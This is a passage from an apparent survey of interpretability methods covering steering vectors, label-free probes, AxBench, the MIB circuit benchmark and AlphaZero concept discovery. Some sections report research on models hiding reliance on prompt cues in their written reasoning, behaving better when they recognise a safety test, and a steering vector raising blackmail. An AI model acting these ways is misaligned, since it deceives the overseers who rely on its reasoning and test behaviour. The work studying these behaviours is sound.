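*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt one check for confounds, which is to compare steering vectors made from different data. The reasoning behind the check is that if the vectors point the same way, they presumably share the concept and not the quirks of each dataset.

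Nguyen and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model may follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, which makes the written reasoning a poor guide to how it reached the answer. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a tip from an insider who had obtained the answer unethically. Their steering vector was the difference in mean activations between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that didn't.

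Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. The table shows its results for the professor cue on three standard sets of questions. The last column is the share of answers choosing the cued option in which the model never mentioned the cue.

| Questions | Started mentioning the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Chose the cued option without mentioning the cue |
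|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% → 5% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% → 37% |

On GPQA, the net change is small because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out, as with the averages that Tan and colleagues broke down. Most of the gain there also came from answers that hadn't followed the cue, so steering did little to reveal hidden reliance on it.

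The results on MMLU are more encouraging, but they don't show what the vector represents. The published rates imply that, among answers that did not choose the cued option, mentions of the cue rose from about 59% to 86%. A vector for "be open about your reasoning" could have this effect, since a model may consider a cue and reject it, but so could a vector for "comment on any cue in the prompt". Steering barely changed how often the model chose the cued option, so it did not simply make the model rely on the cue more.

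The similarity between the vectors' directions predicted these effects poorly. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors made from different question sets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64. Two random directions in a space of this size almost never have a similarity above 0.05, so the vectors clearly had something in common, but steering with them had no consistent effect. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector from BBH was nearly perpendicular to the one from MMLU (cosine similarity 0.04) but still increased mentions of the cue on MMLU.

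Nguyen and colleagues also trained vectors by gradient descent to make the model write responses that mention the cue. On MMLU, all four of their methods for constructing vectors raised mentions of the cue by 24 to 28 points in Gemma-3 12B. On GPQA, the trained vectors were almost exactly perpendicular to the averaged ones.

This is compatible with Braun's findings, because Braun compared the pairs within a dataset, while Nguyen and colleagues compared finished vectors from different datasets or methods. Nguyen and colleagues weakened their comparison by using overfitted probes to choose a separate layer for each vector, and most of the vectors that matched no others came from very early layers. The choice of layers can't explain the difference between trained and averaged vectors, which they compared at the same layer.

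### Pairs without truth labels

A researcher who labels statements as true or false may build their own mistakes and assumptions into the resulting direction. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method that Levinstein and Herrmann later tested. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no". One version in each pair must be right, but CCS doesn't use labels showing which.

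The most obvious difference between the two versions is the answer word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, do the same for "no", and rescale both groups. They then train a linear probe to minimise the loss (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions. A probe that always outputs 0.5 makes the first term zero but has a loss of 0.25 from the second, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of only 0.01.

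The probe's answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. A probe with every answer reversed has the same loss, so someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that arbitrary properties can satisfy this loss as well as truth does. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a banana, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with

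p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. This probe outputs "yes" for every question that mentions a banana and "no" for all the others. No probe can have a lower loss, including one that detects truth perfectly.

They also proved that a probe can be changed to give the opposite answer on any chosen set of questions without increasing the loss, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses the answer but leaves both terms of the loss the same. For example, reversing a perfect truth probe's answers to every question about France would not change the loss.

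These proofs allow the probe to be any function, but CCS uses a linear probe, which can find only what the activations make linearly available. Detecting the banana isn't enough, because both versions of a question mention it and would get the same score. The probe needs a direction for the exclusive-or of "the question mentions a banana" and "the answer is yes", like the exclusive-or that hid colour in Othello-GPT. A network might not have such a direction, so experiments are needed to show whether the problem arises in practice.

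Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) by adding distractors to its training data. They made two versions of each film review, one labelled positive and one labelled negative, and added the same randomly chosen word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of both. CCS then tended to find a direction that sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by sentiment. In another experiment, they added the opinion of a character called Alice about the topic of a text, and the probe often predicted Alice's opinion instead of the actual topic. Simpler unsupervised methods, such as taking the main principal component of the differences, made similar mistakes. This suggests that the problem comes from searching for whatever stands out in the pairs, not from the details of the CCS loss.

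Nobody adds random words to a real dataset, and "banana" is easy to notice and remove, but a property that the researcher hasn't noticed would mislead CCS in the same way. The Alice example is more realistic, because ordinary text is full of other people's opinions and keeping track of them can help a model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes detected the absence of negation instead of truth, even though nobody had inserted anything into the data.

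Leaving out the labels removes one source of error, but it also removes information that would rule out many wrong answers. A CCS probe only has to be consistent, whereas a supervised truth probe has to agree with its training labels, so the researcher still needs some labelled questions to find out what the CCS probe tracks.

### One vector, four tasks

All these methods assume that a direction has one meaning, even if that meaning mixes the intended concept with confounds. John Hewitt, who co-introduced control tasks, challenges this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

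In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, one for each of four tasks. Adding α₁v to the model's activations steered it towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, without affecting the others. Each of the other strengths steered it towards a different task. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a larger multiple of a direction should mean more of the same feature, but in this experiment different multiples of v produced different behaviours.

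In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Adding both at once steered it towards an unrelated third task, whereas the hypothesis would predict a combination of the first two.

A small calculation shows how a network could respond this way. Suppose that a vector is added at strength s and that later layers compute two scores:

task A = max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1)

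task B = max(0, s − 1)

Raising the steering strength from 1 to 2 lowers task A's score from 1 to 0 and raises task B's from 0 to 1. Functions like max(0, s) are common in neural networks, so different lengths of the same vector could act as different signals. Similarly, a unit that activates only when two vectors are both present could trigger a behaviour that neither vector produces alone.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent optimized them to have these strange properties and the model may never produce anything like them on its own. A difference in means comes from activations the model computed while processing real text, so it seems more likely to correspond to a feature the model uses.

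Hewitt rejects this distinction. Averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and it isn't clear why they should count as features. Trained vectors also steer better than averaged ones and do less damage to the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who considers naturalness important should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

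The evidence supports claims about control better than claims about representation. A vector can steer well through a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so better steering doesn't mean that trained vectors are closer to what the model itself uses. Hewitt's examples show that successful steering at one strength can't establish what a direction means at another. They don't show that the model's own features are nonlinear, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

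Averaged vectors have a milder version of this problem. For example, the "angry" vector increased blackmail at low strength and reduced it at high strength.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

These uncertainties matter when a company uses steering to judge whether a model is safe. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so one way to estimate its normal behaviour is to suppress that recognition. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos and described the results in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety.

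According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a linear probe for evaluation awareness and found that the model recognised tests between 8% and 17% of the time. Suppressing that representation led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

Astral Codex Ten points out that this doesn't reveal how much of the awareness the intervention removed. It could have been 1% or 100%, and the model's true rate of misbehaviour depends on which. Two invented cases show how much:

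- A model recognises 17% of its tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 6% of the rest, for an overall rate of 5%. Removing all its awareness raises the rate to 6%.
- A model recognises 80% of its tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 25% of the rest, which also gives 5% overall. Removing its awareness in one out of every 20 tests it recognises raises the rate to 6%.

The measured increase is the same for both models, but the true rate is 6% for one and 25% for the other. The probe's figure of 8–17% supports the first case, but only if the probe detects most of the awareness. If it missed some forms, its figure would be too low, and a vector made from the same examples would probably fail to suppress those forms too.

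The increase might also have come from something else in the vector. A model that detects signs of a test may also treat the request more cautiously, and a direction built from such cases could include that caution. Suppressing the direction would then make the model comply more often with requests for misuse, even if recognising the test had no effect. Anthropic saw something similar when it suppressed sparse autoencoder features that represented security risks and unsafe code, in order to make Mythos less aggressive. The model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to recognise actions it should avoid.

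Further measurements could narrow this down. A separate probe built from different examples could estimate how much awareness remained. Suppressing random directions of the same size would show how much any disturbance increases misuse. Researchers would also need to check whether the model had become less capable, which Astral Codex Ten says Anthropic didn't report. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) found that steering tends to degrade a model's general performance, often badly, and that many studies underestimate the damage or don't measure it. Anthropic also designed tests that were harder to recognise, which reduces evaluation awareness without requiring a direction for it.

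## How do the methods compare on the same concepts?

Researchers usually test a probe, a circuit or a steering vector on data they chose for that method, so comparing scores across studies doesn't show which method works better. Two benchmarks from 2025 allow fairer comparisons. AxBench tests probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on the same concepts, while the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests ways of finding circuits and the variables of an algorithm.

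### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features for two Gemma models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each concept has 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and works the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. The other half are Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions, and these are the same for every concept.

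The detection test uses about 72 new texts per concept. Some are hard negatives, which contain a related word in a different sense. For the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions while the researchers steer it towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

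score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (out of 2) |
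|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its published name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present. For steering, it means adding an instruction to include the concept.

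The differences among the top three detectors are not statistically significant. All three are only slightly better than a classifier that counts words and uses no activations. Garg found the same problem in earlier probing studies. AxBench therefore shows that difference in means and probes are good at detecting concepts in this kind of text, but not how much they would add where the wording is less obvious.

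The methods differ much more clearly in steering. Prompting scored nearly four times as high as difference in means, and its lead was wider on the larger model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest to prompting among the single-vector methods. It trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model write the positive examples. A vector trained by gradient descent only to make the model write those examples scored 0.026, so training by gradient descent doesn't guarantee good steering.

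The data may have weakened the results for difference in means. The positive and negative examples answer different instructions and were written by different models, so the average difference includes whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. The carefully matched pairs that other researchers use for steering would remove much of this unrelated difference. AxBench tests contrastive steering in a harder setting, with easily produced, loosely matched examples.

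*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate comparison on four models, in which prompting also did better than editing activations, which often made the text less coherent. Among the interpretability methods, the logit lens beat both probes and sparse autoencoders. The ten topics were words or phrases such as "coffee", "chess" and "San Francisco". These suited the logit lens unusually well because it has a ready-made direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, so a benchmark with different concepts could rank the methods differently.

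### Why a good detector can steer badly

The probe in AxBench detected concepts as well as difference in means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Correlated noise can produce a gap like this.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the concept shifts them by (1, 0). Everything else in the text adds noise, with a variance of 1 in each number and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so noise that raises the second number usually raises the first too. With enough examples the noise averages out, and the difference in means is (1, 0).

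The best linear classifier multiplies that difference by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix Σ:

w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

Only the direction matters, so the classifier's weights can be written as (1, −0.8), which points about 39 degrees away from the concept. The second number contains no information about the concept by itself, but it helps estimate the noise in the first. If noise has raised the second number by 1, it has probably raised the first by about 0.8, so the classifier subtracts that amount.

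This makes (1, −0.8) a better detector than (1, 0). Along both directions, the average scores for texts with and without the concept differ by 1, but the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 along (1, 0) to √(1 + 0.64 − 1.28) = 0.6 along (1, −0.8). If the noise is bell-shaped, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

(1, −0.8) is worse as a steering vector. Adding it raises the first number by 1, as intended, but also lowers the second by 0.8, and later layers respond to both changes. At five times the strength, the second number is four standard deviations from its value without steering.

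The mismatch can be much larger than 39 degrees. If the noise in the second number had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, with the same correlation, the best classifier would point along (1, −8), which is 83 degrees from the concept. Its AUROC would still be 0.88. Adding a vector of length 1 in this direction would shift the concept by only 0.12, and almost all of the change would be to something unrelated. Real activations have thousands of numbers that a classifier can use in this way. AxBench's scores are consistent with this explanation, but they don't prove that noise is the cause.

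The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) cite a 2014 neuroimaging paper on why a detector's weights may not reflect the signal alone. They therefore treat the directions in the decoder, which rebuilds activations, as the features, rather than the weights of the encoder, which detects those features. In AxBench, each autoencoder entry has one vector for detection and another for steering, while a probe has to use the same vector for both.

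Removing the noise correction doesn't always fix the problem. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Gemma model questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. The difference in means between the two sets of questions separated them with an AUROC of 1. But adding this difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The difference was almost perpendicular to a direction that favours refusal words such as "cannot" (cosine similarity −0.06).

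Adding the concept's own direction is right in the two-dimensional example, but the concept may be the wrong target here. The two sets of questions differ in whether the thing asked about exists, not in whether the model answers "I don't know." A model can detect an unfamiliar name and still make up an answer.

Galeone and colleagues also found a direction that worked for both detection and control. Taken from the model's output weights, it detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code formatting, and adding it stopped the model from doing so on every query. The angle between a detection direction and a control direction did not predict which behaviours could be steered. When they built the two directions independently, the angle was close to 90 degrees for steerable and unsteerable behaviours alike, so researchers have to test whether a detector can steer.

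### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both halves of AxBench, detection and steering, partly because of how their entries were named. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically generated names tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings. When they ignored the names and picked the entry that best separated each concept's training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

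Jørgensen and Hansen argue that better labelling can help with steering too. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each autoencoder entry, they measured the share of words in each post that activated it, and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

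On the larger Gemma model, entries chosen this way steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline for several of the forums. Prompting still did better. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of autoencoders.

This is an improvement over the AxBench result, but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which tested other concepts and other layers. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on the AxBench concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier for any method and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They also used 20 responses per setting to choose the steering strength, while AxBench used ten.

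Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the concepts for which the autoencoder had a good match, while AxBench required an entry for every concept on its list, however poor the best one was. This difference probably explains why choosing entries with labels helped steering in Jørgensen and Hansen's study but not in AxBench. In another test, they gave their chosen entries the original automatic names again, and those entries still steered better than randomly chosen ones. So their procedure names entries better and also finds ones that are easier to steer with.

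Better selection has produced smaller gains on AxBench's own concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter that uses both the texts that activate an entry and the effect of steering with it. Averaged over different cut-offs, the filter improved the steering score by 23% from a baseline of 0.140. Prompting had scored 0.731 on the same model and layer.

The rebuttal to AxBench shows that sparse autoencoder dictionaries do contain directions that steer well for some concepts, but the published names often fail to identify these directions. Jørgensen and Hansen found them using human-written tags, so an autoencoder used this way needs labelled data, as a probe does.

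### Circuits on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests circuit methods on four kinds of task: indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. It also fixes the counterfactual prompt for each example in advance, so researchers can't improve a method's score by choosing a more convenient one.

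Each method ranks the parts of the model by importance. The evaluators build circuits of different sizes from that ranking, keeping between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections, and calculate the faithfulness f of each. They then summarise the curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the share of connections kept. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between that curve and 1 (0 is best). If one method's circuits match the full model at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. If another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at half of the sizes and 2.5 at the other half, its CPR is higher, at 1.5, but its CMD is 1 because none of its circuits behaves like the model.

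Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, did best overall. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across models and tasks, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. For indirect object identification, patching every connection exactly scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, although it should in principle beat an approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it fell short because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately, which can miss the effect of changing several together.

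They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check rankings of its connections against the right answer. Integrated gradients scored an AUROC of up to 0.81 at picking out the true connections. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking.

A 2025 competition added eight more methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods gave the strongest CPR scores, while discarding connections whose effect changed sign between examples gave especially good CMD scores. It names no overall winner because the best method depends on the measure. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that a modified way of calculating gradients had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second-best on the other two.

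The largest jump on the leaderboard came in September 2026, and it shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains an importance score for every component. At each step, the method picks a circuit size at random, largely replaces the activations of lower-ranked components with counterfactual ones, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. It averaged a CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

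A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits typically favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that push towards the right answer, but they are poor copies of the model. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. A random ranking scores about 0.25 from the largest sizes alone.

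A month later, in *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared Matryoshka attribution's circuits with those from their own method on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because it overshot, but their method had the better (lower) CMD. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 9.1 for their method and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution, so the average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92.

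Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed their method to address a weakness of testing components one at a time. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, patching the name movers alone had an effect of only 0.14, because the backup heads took over. Patching the backup heads had an effect of 0.74, so ranking by these figures would put the backups first. When the researchers held later heads at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Their method therefore patches many different sets of heads and learns which heads matter in combination.

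They also introduced two scores. The first measures how much removing a circuit harms the task, and the second subtracts the harm to other tasks. Across 15 combinations of model and task, their method beat Matryoshka attribution on the first score in 12 cases and on the second in 13, but lost on faithfulness in 8. Each method did best on the quantity its training rewards, since Matryoshka attribution is trained by keeping the circuit and replacing the rest, while the new method is trained by replacing the circuit. Patching heads one at a time and ranking them by signed effect nearly matched the new method on all three scores, averaging 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47 against 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48.

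All of these results come from replacing activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, so MIB's ranking may not hold with other ablations.

### Finding a variable

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find a variable of a proposed algorithm inside an activation. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. Each figure is an average over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

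| Where the variable is supposed to lie | Position of the right option | Country of a city | The carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Individual numbers in the activation | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
| Principal components | 53% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 37% (56%) |
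| The whole activation | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it is the only method here that uses the algorithm to learn its directions. The three methods below it in the table use the algorithm only to choose among existing units. More surprisingly, autoencoder entries did no better than the raw numbers in the activation. This agrees with AxBench's results, although the concepts here were quite different and a causal test replaced the judge.

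The low scores for the carried 1 may not reflect a weakness in the methods. Mueller and colleagues note that the models may add without a variable for the carried 1, or may store that variable nonlinearly. In the 2025 competition, two nonlinear versions of distributed alignment search raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that the gain may come from the nonlinear map rather than the model, the problem that Sutter and colleagues had identified.

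### Why there is no overall ranking

AxBench doesn't evaluate circuits, and MIB's circuit scores don't cover probes or steering vectors, because the methods produce different kinds of output. An AUROC is calculated from a score for each text, and a steering test needs a vector to add to an activation. A circuit is a set of components, so it provides neither. A probe or steering vector is a direction at one layer and doesn't specify which components to keep, so it has no faithfulness score.

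AxBench also covers concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while MIB's circuit tests cover how a model completes a task such as choosing between two names. To look for a circuit for the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher must first choose a behaviour that depends on that concept, and each choice could give a different circuit.

Researchers could compare probes and steering vectors with distributed alignment search in MIB's test of variables, which accepts any direction in an activation. To include circuits, which that test leaves out, they could measure how selectively each method disables a behaviour, using a score like the one Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose. However, a steering vector might score highest without explaining anything, and people carry out circuit analyses mainly to get an explanation.

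Combining several scores into one requires deciding how much weight to give each. Even among the methods AxBench compares, the ranking depends on those weights. Difference in means ranks first for detection and prompting ranks first for steering, so someone building a monitor would reasonably choose a different method from someone trying to change a model's behaviour.

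## Can these methods find what nobody thought to look for?

In both AxBench and MIB, researchers specify what each method has to find, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the carried 1 in addition, so neither benchmark tests whether a method can find something nobody thought to look for.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when a researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs, and an output when the researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. The paper calls a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

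They use this distinction to explain the mixed record of sparse autoencoders, attributing the poor results to tasks where the researcher specifies the concept in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the values a sparse autoencoder computed from those activations. The second classifier did no better, even when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. Sparse autoencoders also showed no advantage in AxBench's tests of detection and steering.

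Peng and colleagues suggest that autoencoders do poorly at detection because they lose information when they rebuild an activation. That can't be the whole explanation, because a representation with less information can still be easier to learn from, especially with few labels. The autoencoder didn't show this advantage even in the tests with few examples.

The good results come from tasks where the method has to supply the concept. Movva and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of news headlines that predict reader engagement. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the learned features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model name each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods such as topic modelling, and human raters found the hypotheses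 more helpful. A separate study applied the same approach to the human judgments used to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to mark down responses that emphasised environmental sustainability.

An unreliable entry does less harm in this kind of work than in a detector. Once an entry has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement, without using the autoencoder again. This check can catch false suggestions, but if the dictionary has no entry for a concept that matters, the procedure will neither suggest the concept nor show that it is missing.

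The two kinds of task overlap somewhat. Movva and colleagues didn't name a concept in advance, but they needed an engagement figure for every headline. A linear probe trained on the same figures would also search for whatever predicts engagement, but it would return a single direction that mixes all the relevant properties. The autoencoder returns separate entries that someone can name one at a time. Its advantage here comes both from separating the properties and from not needing the concept beforehand.

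Peng and colleagues also allow for exceptions on the other side, citing work in which better-chosen autoencoder entries compete with other methods at steering towards known concepts. Their distinction fits what each method has been good at so far, but establishing it as a rule would require comparing the methods on the same discovery task. The auditing tests described below come closest to that.

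### Surprises from a search for something else

Methods that start from a named concept can still lead researchers to an unexpected one. Linear probes for black and white pieces failed in Othello-GPT, which was a sign of a problem with the labels, although researchers found the right labels by other means.

In chess, nobody has yet found the better labels. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but the network might still store the same concepts there nonlinearly, or discard them after using them to choose a move. Researchers can see from the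 drop in accuracy that their list of concepts no longer fits, but not what should replace it.

Circuit analysis gives a more specific clue because it points to a component. In the indirect object circuit, for example, patching revealed heads that unexpectedly lower the right answer's score, but the researchers still had to work out what those heads were doing.

### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to show that its network nonetheless represents many human chess concepts. Such probes can find only concepts that AlphaZero shares with human players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later searched for concepts that human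 players don't have.

They used a contrast, as in contrastive steering, but nobody wrote the pairs. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the line of play it rated best and compared it with lines that it considered and rated worse. They then looked for a vector v that scores higher on the better line at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

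Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation after t moves of the better line, z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of the worse one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimising that sum sets most of them to zero. (A vector of all zeros also satisfies the formula, so a working search has to require some minimum gap as well.)

Suppose the activations after the first and second moves are [2, 5] and [3, 4] in the better line, and [1, 5] and [1, 6] in the worse one. The vector [1, 0] qualifies because it gives the better line a higher score after each move, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The vector [0, 1] fails because it gives the better line a lower score after the second move, 4 against 6.

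Many vectors can fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added other worse lines that branched off at different moves. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, and skipped pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally. They used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves as best, to favour advanced ideas.

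Most of the vectors they found were of no use, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Two filters removed these:

- **Can another player learn it?** For each vector, the researchers collected positions where it separated AlphaZero's choice from a worse line. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.
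- **Is it new to people?** The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions from each set of activations. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the same number of human ones. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Fewer than 2% of the original vectors remained. The second filter tests novelty fairly indirectly, since an idea that people know but seldom play could pass it.

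Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They were given no names or descriptions for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
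| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

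Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts once, changes with this pattern and average can't have a standard error much below 0.3, though the gain would still be clearly above zero.

It is less certain what the grandmasters learned. They may have only realised that the puzzles rewarded strange-looking moves, as Schut and colleagues note. The test on the earlier version of AlphaZero included a control group trained on random positions, but the test on the grandmasters had no such control. A second group that studied solutions to unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to show whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or a general lesson about AlphaZero's style.

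Even so, the study shows that a researcher can use a contrastive method without knowing what separates the two sides of the contrast, provided the examples can be sorted by behaviour. Here they were sorted by AlphaZero's own ratings. Chess makes this unusually easy because the program rates thousands of alternatives as it plays. Text has no built-in scores, although human ratings of a chatbot's answers could serve a similar purpose.

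The drawback is that the result has no name. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help much without the examples.

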